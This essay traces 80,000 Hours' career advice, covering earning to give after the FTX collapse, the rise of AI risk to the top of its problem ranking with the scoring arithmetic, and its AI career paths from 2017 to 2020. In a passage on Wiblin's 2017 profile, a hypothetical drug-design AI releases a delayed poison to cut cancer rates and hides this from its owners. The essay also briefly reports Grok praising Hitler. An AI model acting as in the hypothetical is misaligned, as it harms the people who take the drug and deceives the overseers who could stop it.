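Earning to give still looked exceptionally promising on paper for anyone who could become extremely rich, because one such person could give more than everyone else on the path combined. *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* (Hoffower, 2022) puts the fortune of the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at $26 billion, most of which he had pledged to give away. To match $26 billion in a year, about 1.6 million people would each have to donate the 2014 average of $16,500.

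Bankman-Fried had donated to 80,000 Hours early in his career. The organisation featured him on its earning-to-give page and profiled him as one of its readers. Wiblin interviewed him for its podcast in February 2022, and the episode, *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good*, came out that April.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had used billions of dollars of customers' deposits to bail out a hedge fund linked to it, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. The staff of his grantmaking organisation, the Future Fund, resigned, and charities that had counted on its grants were left short of money.

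80,000 Hours removed most references to Sam Bankman-Fried but kept his profile and podcast page as a public record, with notes about the collapse of FTX. Wiblin recorded a new introduction to the episode on 1 December. In February 2023 the interim chief executive, Brenton Mayer, wrote that the organisation deeply regretted trusting Bankman-Fried. Its article on earning to give now says that staff felt "ashamed about our past promotion of him".

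80,000 Hours (2023) listed the resulting changes to its advice that May. It now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example and was more sceptical of trying to become extremely rich in order to donate, though it did not rule this out. It told readers to limit the possible damage before looking for large gains, to care about character as well as impact, and not to do things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards for the sake of a greater good. The staff also cut back on language about doing "the most" good. They didn't agree on every detail, but generally found it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to maximise single-mindedly had contributed to his decisions.

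80,000 Hours also started vetting its case studies more carefully. This is worth doing, but checking a reader's story would probably not have exposed a fraud hidden from FTX's own customers. The caution about extreme ambition is likely to help more, because it doesn't depend on identifying dishonest people in advance.

The collapse complicated the 2015 argument because it damaged the reputation of earning to give but also destroyed a large source of funding, which should have made ordinary donations more valuable. 80,000 Hours did take the lost funding into account elsewhere. It moved founding new projects out of its priority paths, partly because money had become harder to get and partly because so many new projects had recently started.

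### What the 2023 guide recommends

The second edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide came out the same year. One of its chapters, *Which jobs help people the most?*, describes earning to give mostly as a baseline. Readers can work out how much good they could do by donating from the best-paid harmless job that suits them, and then look for something better. The chapter puts this baseline at 100 lives saved or more over a career. On launch day in 2011, MacAskill had told members to expect over 10,000.

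The guide suggests that only about 10% of the people 80,000 Hours advises one-on-one should earn to give. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 15% from 2015, because advisers tend to choose people who could do unusually well in other high-impact jobs.

Its main example is the blogger Jeff Kaufman. At Google he could earn $250,000, donate half, and live on almost twice the $65,000 salary of a typical charity head, while his donations paid for about two such salaries. This is the 2011 argument about Sophie applied to a real person. But the current 80,000 Hours article adds that there may have been no good charity heads in Kaufman's areas of interest who needed the money. In 2022 Kaufman left Google to help build a system that monitors wastewater for new pandemics. He and his wife still planned to give away more than 30% of their income, but they expected most of their impact to come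 from their work.

The guide still recommends that people earn to give if they suit a high-paying job but not the other options, or if they are very unsure which problem matters most. Earning to give can also be the right choice for someone who wants to support an area that is short of money.

The guide is much stricter about harmful work than MacAskill was in 2011. It defines earning to give as work whose direct effects are neutral or positive, and it calls doing harm for the greater good "almost never a good idea", even when the donations seem to outweigh the harm. This excludes the morally controversial jobs that MacAskill had defended under the Strong Claim. Readers still have to decide which jobs are harmful, and the guide expresses little concern about some of them. For example, it says that many financial traders mostly move money from rich people to other rich people.

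The guide also addresses the old fear that donors would spend the money on themselves. Hundreds of people had taken up earning to give, many of them with public pledges, and surprisingly few were known to have simply dropped their plans. This is encouraging, though people who quietly stop giving are the least likely to tell 80,000 Hours. The guide is more worried about the few who get very rich, because power corrupts. It advises them to set up a board and formal rules, and to find advisers who can keep them in check.

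### Earning to give in 2026

The position has changed little since then. *Which careers help the most people?*, the same chapter in the 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' guide, again calls earning to give a baseline, but gives no percentage. MacAskill had used the example of Oskar Schindler in 2011 to defend some controversial jobs. The 2026 chapter instead tells readers that they are probably not Schindler, and that they should turn down a job that seems morally wrong even if its benefits appear to outweigh the harm.

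In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours site menu still listed earning to give below the AI-focused careers, which include grantmaking for AI safety.

That order makes sense given how much money has reached the field. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' August 2026 career review, *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. By 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb for neglectedness, a dollar donated in 2025 did roughly a fortieth as much good as one donated in 2017. The real drop is probably smaller, because the field had so few people in 2017 that it would have struggled to spend much more.

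Far more money may come from the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026 that these pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. That sum would shrink if the company's value fell, and people don't always keep such promises. But Anthropic has real products and revenue, so charities are less likely to have to return the money than they were after FTX collapsed.

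All this strengthens the 2015 argument, at least for AI. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the extra person the money would usually go unspent for another year. Someone who donates $50,000 a year funds far less. The comparison overstates the grantmaker's impact, because the grantmaker speeds up the spending but doesn't add to the total. Muehlhauser is also describing jobs at his own organisation, which is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. But other major funders have told 80,000 Hours that they have the same shortage of staff.

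The new wealth also affects when to give. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Kaufman considered drawing on his savings to donate more than his usual half. He reasoned that charities need money early to grow enough to use the coming billions well. The same reasoning weakens the case for starting a career in order to donate in ten years.

Donors from outside the AI industry still have one clear advantage, their independence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, does not take donations from AI companies or their executives. Transformer also expects little of the Anthropic money to reach campaigners such as PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development. Both need donors who earned their money elsewhere. People who put global poverty first have less reason to change their plans, although some of the new donors may well also give to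 GiveWell's charities.

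## How AI risk came to head the problem list in 2016

Some of the founders were already worried about human extinction while they were telling the public about bankers and malaria nets. Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that one reason for starting the organisation was to have a group that could give existential risk a prominent place. The founders wanted Giving What We Can to keep its focus on poverty, though its members could count donations to reduce existential risk towards their pledge.

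In 2012 the people around 80,000 Hours often argued about which problems to prioritise. Niel Bowerman and Todd were in a group that wanted to reduce existential risk. Others favoured the health charities that GiveWell recommends, farm animals, or recruiting more people to effective altruism. One intern spent his time at 80,000 Hours setting up what became Animal Charity Evaluators. Wiblin, who later wrote the profile explaining why AI risk was so pressing, recalled that he and his colleagues were sceptical when they first heard about AI risk in 2009, and grew more concerned as they read more.

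### From malaria to extinction

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, Todd later described the search that led him to AI. At each step he looked for a problem bigger and more neglected than the one before.

He started with global health. The poorest 800 million people in the world are about 20 times poorer than an American on the poverty line, and money matters more to people who have less, so helping them should do about 20 times as much good. Choosing the best health programmes perhaps multiplies that by five, which makes the best work in global health about 100 times as effective as a typical effort to help people in a rich country.

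Factory farming looked bigger still. By Todd's count, which includes fish, about a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, and philanthropists spend only about $400 million a year trying to end the practice. Some of that money funded a set of campaigns that persuaded hundreds of companies to give up eggs from caged hens. The campaigns cost $85 million over ten years and spared about a billion birds, at less than nine cents each.

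Farm animals can't vote or buy things, so governments and markets largely ignore their interests. Todd pointed out that the same is true of people who haven't been born yet. If the Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, with one new generation each century, a million generations are still to come.

Todd argued that a nuclear war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. If only people alive today counted, it would be about 1% worse.

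He then compared the existential risks with one another. He thought climate change would do enormous damage but probably wouldn't end civilisation, and philanthropists already spend $6 billion to $10 billion a year on it. They spend about $1 billion on preventing pandemics, although an engineered virus could kill most people on Earth. AI seemed even more important to him, because machines smarter than people would be like a new intelligent species. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but fewer than 300,000 survive in the wild, and their fate depends on what humans do.

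This account simplifies the history. Todd and Bowerman were keen on existential risk by 2012, two years before 80,000 Hours published its first list of problems, so the list was partly a test of a view they already held. The argument also relies on different kinds of evidence. Trials and prices support the claims about health and hens, but nobody can run a trial on extinction, and the case for extending concern to future generations is a moral argument that some people reject.

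### AI on the site before 2016

80,000 Hours first wrote about AI's importance for the long-term future in a blog post in 2013. Its first list of problems, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, followed in 2014. The team gave each of 11 causes marks out of five. These are five of them:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
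| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The team did not rank AI separately but included it under global catastrophic risks, which it ranked third, as one of several new technologies that might prove dangerous this century. The team called this an unusual view that it took seriously. It gave these risks a low mark for tractability because nobody knew which projects would reduce them, and some projects might backfire. Research into the dangers of synthetic biology, for example, could help someone discover a dangerous use for it.

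The marks add up to 11 for catastrophic risks and 10 for global health. But the team hadn't tied them to a fixed scale, so a one-point lead could mean almost anything. The order also depended heavily on the reader's outlook. The team thought someone more sceptical about unproven projects might put global health third and leave catastrophic risks out of the top five.

The top two causes were the ones 80,000 Hours and its parent charity worked on. The team acknowledged the conflict of interest but said it had chosen this work because it rated these causes so highly. That was a reasonable answer for 2014. The team thought the greater danger would come later, when it might be reluctant to change its mind about work it was already doing.

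By April 2015, 80,000 Hours listed AI as a separate challenge in *The four big challenges* (2015). The article compared the handful of researchers working on AI risk, who had a couple of million dollars between them, with the tens of thousands of computer scientists making machines more powerful. The 2016 ranking therefore followed about three years of growing attention to AI risk.

### How the scoring works

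The new ranking used a more exact method. Open Philanthropy had created the basic framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that people could solve by doubling the work on it. Neglectedness depends on how much work there is already. Put together:

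**good done by one extra person = scale × share solved by doubling the work ÷ number of people already working on it**

For example, if 50 people work on a problem and another 50 would solve 10% of it, each new person would solve about 0.2%.

The quantities vary so much that 80,000 Hours converts them into points:

| Points | Scale, as a cut in extinction risk | Scale, as years of healthy life saved each year | Neglectedness, as yearly spending | Solvability, as share solved by doubling the work |
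|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Two points are worth a factor of ten, so one point is worth the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The points are logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms: log(A × B) = log A + log B. Adding up a problem's points is therefore the same as multiplying the three quantities. If one problem is ten times bigger than another, a hundred times more neglected and ten times harder to solve, it gains two points, gains four and loses two. It ends up four points ahead, which means a hundred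 times more good per extra person. In general:

**how many times more promising = 10^(lead in points ÷ 2)**

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a lead of four points or more, and treats three or fewer as a close call.

The ranking method changed slightly after AI reached the top. The first version, from April 2016, scored solvability by qualitative judgement. In February 2017 the team, with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, redefined solvability as the effect of doubling the work on a problem, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains. The team also stopped counting work that helps with a problem only by accident. AI ranked first under both versions.

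### The score for AI

The 2017 version of Wiblin's profile illustrates the danger with an imaginary drug company. Its algorithms design new compounds so well that the staff stop supervising them closely. The owners tell the system to reduce cancer rates. It designs a drug that prevents cancer but also releases a poison years later, because people who die young don't get cancer. By then almost everyone has taken it. Wiblin worried that a machine might carry out an instruction in a way its owners would hate, and hide this so that nobody stopped it.

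He gave AI 15 out of 16 points for scale and estimated a 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years. A score of 14 represents a 1% risk and 16 represents 10%, so 15 represents about 3.2%.

He gave neglectedness 8 out of 12 because the field had about $10 million a year and fewer than 100 people. He gave solvability 4 out of 8, guessing that doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1%. The total score was 27 points.

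The formula gives the same result in plain numbers. A risk of 3.2%, times 1%, divided by 100 people, is 0.00032%, so one extra person would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about one in 300,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people then alive, this is like saving about 24,000 lives. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on such absolute figures and uses the points only to compare problems.

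Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference website, reported that the 2016 ranking made AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of ten areas. The 2017 scale gives a similar result. Easily prevented diseases in the poorest countries and India cause the loss of 200 million to 500 million years of healthy life a year, which scores about 13 points for scale. Spending is about $300 billion a year, which scores zero for neglectedness. Even if doubling that spending solved the whole problem, health would score 8 points for solvability and 21 in total. AI would be six points ahead, which means exactly a thousand times more promising. Any lower solvability score for health would put the ratio above a thousand.

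| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| Health in developing countries, at most | 13 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

AI risk ranks above health mostly because it is more neglected, since health already gets so much money. AI risk's greater scale makes it only ten times more promising than health, and its difficulty makes it 100 times less promising.

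### How far the result can move

A single large error would shrink AI's lead without removing it. Several together could reverse it:

| Change to the AI estimate | AI's total | Compared with health at 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27 | 1,000 times as promising |
| Doubling the work removes 0.1% of the risk, instead of 1% | 25 | 100 times |
| The field already has $100 million a year, instead of $10 million | 25 | 100 times |
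| The risk is 0.1%, instead of 3.2% | 24 | about 30 times |
| All three changes | 20 | about a third as promising |

Such errors could easily occur together. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may also think that researchers can't do much about it yet, since they would be studying machines that nobody knows how to build.

The scale score also relies on longtermism, though less than one might expect. Suppose a reader cares about the people a catastrophe would kill but gives no weight to the generations it would prevent. A 3.2% chance of killing 7.5 billion people, each with 40 years left to live, is an expected loss of 9.6 billion years of life, or about 96 million a year over a century. That earns 12 points for scale instead of 15. AI's lead over health then falls from six points to three, which is still about a thirtyfold difference, but 80,000 Hours calls a gap of that size a close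 call.

Wiblin's estimate also covered any "serious catastrophe", but the scale is based on extinction. If only one in ten such catastrophes would end civilisation, AI's score should fall by up to two more points.

80,000 Hours never believed that some problems really are 10,000 times more pressing than others, because a very high score may just reflect a mistake and work on less pressing problems can turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. It now says it is "pretty sure" that the order of its list is wrong in at least some ways.

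### What else shared the top tier

AI was one of three problems that 80,000 Hours "recommended" in 2016. The other two, prioritisation research and promoting effective altruism, had tied for first on the 2014 list. 80,000 Hours only "sometimes recommended" the rest of the problems on its 2016 list, including health in developing countries.

AI's lead within this group was small. 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research* estimates that better prioritisation by governments and charities could lower extinction risk by 1% to 10%, and that the field spends $5 million to $10 million a year. On these figures, global priorities research scores about the same as AI for scale and neglectedness, so solvability, the hardest factor to estimate, decided which ranked higher. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that 80,000 Hours has since taken "meta" problems such as global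 priorities research off the list.

### Why 2016

FHI probably did the most to bring AI to 80,000 Hours' attention. Its researchers introduced the founders to the idea that future generations should affect which problems people work on. They were also close colleagues. Bowerman gave up a planned career in climate policy to become FHI's assistant director, and Bostrom and another FHI researcher were among the experts Wiblin consulted for the profile. Most of the other experts also worked on AI safety or funded it. These experts knew the subject best, but people who have chosen to work on a problem are likely to think it important.

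FHI's staff didn't all put AI first. In *Best problems to work on?*, a response to the ranking, the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg called nuclear war the most urgent existential risk, followed by biotechnology and then AI. He thought AI might still come first for groups like his, which could do something about its neglect. He also suggested problems the list had left out, such as ageing, which kills 100,000 people a day.

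Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length for taking AI risk seriously. The 2014 list recommended general books on catastrophic risks, while the April 2015 article recommended *Superintelligence*. Between the two, AI rose from an example to one of the four big challenges. The timing suggests the book influenced this change, though it may mainly have given the team a better statement of arguments they had already heard in Oxford.

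In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat a professional at the board game Go. In March 2016 it won four of five games against one of the best players in the world. Bostrom had predicted in 2014 that this would take ten years. Todd gives AlphaGo as one reason 80,000 Hours settled on AI in 2016. The organisation published the scoring framework a month after the March match.

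AlphaGo can't explain the whole change, because AI was on the list of four challenges before the program had beaten any professional. The score also has no separate term for urgency, so a surprise in Go could raise it only indirectly, by making a catastrophe within 100 years seem more likely or present-day research seem more useful.

New funders made the cause look more respectable. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* examined the subject for the first time and found it plausible that machines would do many or all human cognitive tasks this century. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that people could build AI as a harmless tool, but he changed his mind and came to represent Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders. Total spending rose from $3 million in 2015 to $9 million in 2017. Under the scoring rules, tripling the money lowers a problem's neglectedness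 score by one point, so the new funding slightly weakened AI's case, but it also created jobs that 80,000 Hours could recommend.

Open Philanthropy created the framework, funded AI safety and became the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and its money may have made it easier to keep AI at the top of the list. But the funding doesn't explain where the idea came from, because 80,000 Hours was writing about AI in 2013, and Todd and Bowerman had wanted to work on existential risk before that.

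The change in scoring method was probably as important as any of these. In 2014 the team gave catastrophic risks full marks for being uncrowded, but on a scale of one to five this put them only two marks ahead of global health. On the new logarithmic scale, the same kind of difference is worth eight points, or a factor of 10,000. Giving AI its own entry also helped, because its advantages were no longer obscured by a broad category that included asteroids and nuclear weapons.

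### Objections and replies

Wiblin's profile discussed several experts who disagreed. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake humans, but too gradually for any one of them to gain enormous power. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, doubted that anyone could make useful predictions so far ahead. Wiblin replied that a significant and growing share of experts were worried, and that people don't need to be sure their house will burn down before they buy fire insurance.

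The comparison with insurance justifies doing some work on AI risk, but not ranking it first. Insurance is worth buying when the price is low compared with the risk, and insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. To rank AI above malaria, 80,000 Hours needed an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe was, as well as a reason for caution.

80,000 Hours had little evidence to draw on. Wiblin cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Only 29 answered, and more than half of them gave a better than even chance of machines doing most human jobs by 2050. People interested in the question may have been more likely to reply. The survey was also about when such machines would arrive, which is little evidence of whether they would be dangerous.

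Some people thought it was too early to do anything, because future AI might work so differently that research done in 2017 would be useless. Wiblin answered that human-level AI had perhaps a 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, that some insights depend on earlier ones, and that early work would build up a field for later. His view on timing has since gained support. According to the 2026 guide, the typical forecast for the arrival of AGI on the prediction site Metaculus has fallen since 2020 from 50 years away to five.

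The worry about methods had more merit. Wiblin wrote that a machine would do "exactly, and literally" what its makers programmed it to do. Todd's chapter describes almost the opposite problem. Developers train modern systems by adjusting trillions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and can't directly specify what the systems will do. For example, in July 2025 xAI's engineers told its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler.

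Rachel Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* discusses the complaint that ranking AI above global health favours a hypothetical disaster over current tragedies that people know how to solve. She connects this complaint with the criticism that effective altruists rely too much on numbers. The scoring does give global health up to 100 times as much credit as AI for being solvable. It also treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a certainty of solving a tenth of it. Anyone who rejects that rule has good reason to reject the ranking, because AI's score is based entirely on small chances.

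A more technical objection is that the comparison set a narrow problem against a broad one. 80,000 Hours itself warns that narrow problems tend to score better, and that malaria, for example, would look more pressing than global health as a whole. AI safety was a field of fewer than 100 people, while health in developing countries covered everything from hospitals to vaccines. Most of the $300 billion pays for ordinary care, so it doesn't show that the best malaria charities have all the money they can use. A donor choosing between AI safety and one of those charities should expect a gap much smaller than a thousandfold.

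*Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the usual method as choosing a problem and then looking for good projects within it. It also quotes a warning that a low-ranked problem may still contain outstanding opportunities. This matters a lot for careers, because a person's job offer in global health may be much better than the average job in that field.

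A ranking also depends on which problems are considered. The Borgen Project's *Top Problems in the World That Can Be Solved* presents the 80,000 Hours list alongside one from the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank. In 2012 the think tank asked five economists how best to improve welfare, especially in developing countries, and they ranked reducing undernutrition in young children first. AI wasn't among the ten challenges they considered, so it couldn't have ranked first.

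Later critics also asked how 80,000 Hours ranked problems. The EA Forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the organisation's description of its process, in which staff review one another's articles, send major research to outside experts, and regularly survey specialists and "generalist advisors who share our values". Such surveys can catch factual errors but are less likely to reveal mistakes in the values that the organisation and its advisors share.

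### The 2022 profile

In 2022, Benjamin Hilton replaced the AI profile with a new one, the longest 80,000 Hours had published. It mainly gave his own views, though Howie Lempel, the chief executive, and Arden Koehler, the website director, broadly agreed with its conclusions.

| | Wiblin, 2017 | Hilton, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Serious catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| Risk within 100 years | 1% to 10% | About 10% |
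| Yearly spending | $10 million | $50 million, in 2020 |
| People working on it | Fewer than 100 | About 300 |
| Solvability | Doubling the work cuts the risk by 1% | Moderately tractable, but highly uncertain |

The new estimate was more alarming than the percentages suggest, because an existential catastrophe is worse than a serious one. Hilton included both accidents and deliberate harm, for example if AI made conflicts between countries worse.

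Under the 2017 scoring system, his figures give AI 16 points for scale and about 6.6 for neglectedness. If solvability stayed at 4, the total would be 26.6, almost the same as before. The field had grown a lot, which lowered the neglectedness score, but the higher estimate of the risk raised the scale score by about as much.

One reader asked why only 300 people worked on AI risk after it had been near the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton answered that he had counted strictly, leaving out people still training and those who, like him, wrote about the problem. He also thought the field had too few senior researchers to teach newcomers. This partly supports the sceptics, because adding people does less good when nobody has time to train them. By his estimate, effective altruism had at most about 10,000 committed members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on the long-term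 future, so 300 was a fairly large share.

He acknowledged that the figure was rough, giving a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500 people. That fifteenfold range could change the neglectedness score by more than two points.

Estimates of the risk itself varied even more. Hilton noted that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, and he was open to either being right. Going from 0.5% to 50% adds four points to AI's score, and 80,000 Hours needs a four-point lead to be reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another. With the rest of Hilton's figures unchanged, a risk of 50% makes AI about 3,000 times as promising as health in developing countries. A risk of 0.5% makes it about 30 times as promising, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call.

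## The AI careers recommended from 2017 to 2020

Once 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk at the top of its problem list, readers wanted to know which jobs would help. The field was so small in 2017 that it hardly existed as a career, so 80,000 Hours had to work out what the jobs were while already encouraging people to pursue them.

The recommendations began with technical research. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* includes an AI safety syllabus from August 2016 and a review of machine learning PhDs from June 2017. In machine learning, a program learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

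In 2017 the staff also agreed on their first explicit list of "priority paths", careers they were especially excited about and thought people usually overlooked. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), they surveyed leaders in effective altruism, analysed what was holding back work on the top problems, and asked which jobs they could most easily help people enter. That last criterion is sensible for a small team, but it favours jobs at organisations the team already knows.

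### The ten paths

The full public list came out on 12 August 2018 as 80,000 Hours' *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2018). A summary for the EA Forum followed in September, 80,000 Hours' *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research*. The ten paths were:

| Path | Connection with AI |
|---|---|
| AI policy and strategy | AI career |
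| AI safety technical research | AI career |
| Grantmaking focused on top problems | Can include AI |
| Work in effective altruist organisations | Mostly indirect |
| Operations management in organisations focused on global catastrophic risks and effective altruism | Can include AI |
| Global priorities research | Mostly indirect |
| Biorisk strategy and research | None |
| China specialist | Can include AI |
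| Earning to give in quantitative trading | Only through donations |
| Decision-making psychology, research and implementation | Mostly indirect |

Only the first two were strictly AI careers, but several of the others could lead to work on AI. For example, operations staff handle tasks such as hiring, finance and running offices, and 80,000 Hours was already helping people get such jobs at AI research organisations by 2017.

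80,000 Hours called the ten paths extremely competitive and suggested that people test them if they had a chance of being a good fit. It also named five broader categories and said almost any graduate should suit at least one. These were relevant research, government and policy, work at effective nonprofits, applying an unusual strength in a field that needs it, and, failing those, earning to give.

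Readers could also make their own shortlist. They would pick two to four problems, find out what was holding back progress on each one, and look for careers where they could help with that and do well. Someone worried about pandemics might learn that health ministries lack people who understand virology, and look for a job advising a ministry. Few readers seem to have done this. The staff had already noticed in 2017 that people gave too much weight to the concrete suggestions and too little to finding their own options.

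### Technical safety research

The technical problem is how to design powerful AI systems that do what people want without unintended consequences. *AI safety researcher career review*, a later version of the advice on this path, divides the jobs into research and engineering. A researcher might decide to study whether a robot will let people switch it off, and an engineer would build the simulation and run the tests. Engineers have less say over the direction of the research, but the review encourages them to care about safety because this helps them set better priorities and influence their colleagues.

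The argument for this career was that people were scarcer than money, which was also the wider argument against earning to give. Talented researchers could even get funding for their doctorates. The goal was to get a job at a top research centre and eventually lead safety research there.

A PhD in machine learning at a good university was the usual first step, because academic centres and DeepMind were likely to require one for research roles. Aspiring engineers could take a master's degree or train in industry instead, and people with a background in computational neuroscience might not need to go back to university. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken six years, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job.

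More than half of the people who moved into technical safety through 80,000 Hours in 2017 took a similar path. They were in their early or mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject and knew about effective altruism without being active in it. They read the site's material on AI safety, found its next steps more concrete than those suggested elsewhere, and applied for advice. An adviser then helped them compare this career with their other options, suggested reading and introduced them to researchers. By December, more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming for technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and one of them had published a paper.

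Others came from less closely related fields. In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described Zac Kenton, who had been heading for an academic career in theoretical physics. He read the career guide, became involved in effective altruism, worked as a data scientist after his doctorate and then had an advising session. The adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. He became a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford.

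But the staff had started recommending careers in technical AI safety before they knew how good people needed to be. In early 2018 they asked some key people in AI safety, who thought a candidate should be able to get into one of the top three or so machine learning PhD programmes in the world. By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours had changed this to the top ten in its career review, though it was still unsure of the right bar. Both standards were stricter than the earlier one, so fewer people moved into technical safety through the organisation that year.

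Some people advised in 2017 were therefore following outdated recommendations. 80,000 Hours admitted this and said it should have learned more about the right kind of candidate before advising them. It did not suggest that they switch, because it wasn't confident enough in the new standard for candidates either.

This is a bad mistake for a careers service, since a doctorate takes years. The damage was probably limited because a machine learning PhD also prepares people for engineering, AI policy and earning to give, and demand for these skills has grown ever since. A similar mistake about a narrower degree would have been much worse.

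80,000 Hours' standard for research leads has stayed about the same. Its current review, *AI safety technical research*, still suggests that people who could get into a top-ten PhD programme are on track to lead research. Strong software engineers can apply for some jobs straight away.

### AI policy and strategy

In 2017, 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* argued that this work was as important as technical research and had become more neglected. The number of technical researchers had grown dramatically in the previous few years, while policy had received less attention.

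*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* explains that solving the technical problems would still leave questions such as how to share the benefits of powerful AI widely. The career path covered both working out the answers and putting them into practice. For example, if engineers invented a reliable safety test for AI systems, a strategy researcher might study whether competing companies would use it, and a civil servant might draft a rule requiring them to.

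People who took this path had more varied backgrounds than those who went into technical research. Of those who chose it in 2017, two already worked in government and three others were at top universities. Two people in this group decided to do PhDs, one in law and one in political science. Carina Prunkl had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and expected to stay in that field until she read 80,000 Hours' research. She joined FHI, the Oxford research group, to work on the ethics and governance of AI.

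80,000 Hours' favourite example was a law student named Cullen, described in its review of 2018 (80,000 Hours, 2019). Cullen had planned to become a corporate lawyer and donate part of the salary, or to practise environmental or prison law. In a 2017 advising call, Peter McIntyre suggested AI policy and offered introductions, which led to an internship and then a part-time job at FHI's centre for AI governance. Cullen and the staff both thought this would have been quite unlikely without the call.

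80,000 Hours promoted a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science as a fast route into AI policy for Americans with a science PhD. It also published advice on becoming a congressional staffer. The staff thought this career was open to people without elite degrees too, and wrote on the EA Forum in 2018 that many more people could get a relevant government job than readers seemed to assume.

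80,000 Hours hired Niel Bowerman in 2017 to work full time on AI policy, finding the most urgent gaps in the field and people to fill them. But the field's pioneers had not yet agreed on how to describe it. Whenever the staff wanted to publish something, they ran into controversial questions of framing, so they produced less than they had hoped. 80,000 Hours later thought it may have been inefficient to invest so heavily in writing about AI policy so early.

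The staff also worried about attracting the wrong people. A weak technical researcher mostly wastes their own time, but a careless policy campaigner might persuade officials that AI is an arms race they have to win. The 2017 review therefore promised more emphasis on gaining expertise first and on choosing carefully whom to advise.

### The reversal on career capital

Both AI paths required people to specialise early. For years 80,000 Hours had told beginners to do roughly the opposite.

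In July 2013 80,000 Hours (2013) named technology entrepreneurship and consulting among the careers that looked promising overall. The 2016 guide told readers to build career capital while they were young, because they would probably have the most impact in their forties and nobody could predict which problems would matter most by then. It favoured flexible career capital (the kind useful in many jobs), such as a consultant's general business skills. The site ranked consulting and tech entrepreneurship highest among careers.

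By December 2017 the staff thought these were rarely the best first jobs for people focused on the top problems, most of whom should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. 80,000 Hours gave three reasons.

Narrow career capital is usually more useful to someone who has already chosen a problem. A future AI researcher would learn more about her subject from two years of machine learning than from two years of consulting, which would teach her to make good presentations. The staff still saw a case for consulting if someone was very unsure what to aim for.

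People can also build career capital in jobs that do a lot of good immediately. For example, an assistant at an AI policy institute learns the field and meets the people in it while helping with the institute's research.

Organisations in some priority paths valued immediate work much more than the same work done later. Suppose that work on AI safety loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. If a graduate spends two years in consulting first, her later work is worth 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of what it would have been without the delay. Consulting would have to make her about 56% more productive for the rest of her career to make up for this. If the work lost only 3% of its value a year, an improvement of about 6% would be enough.

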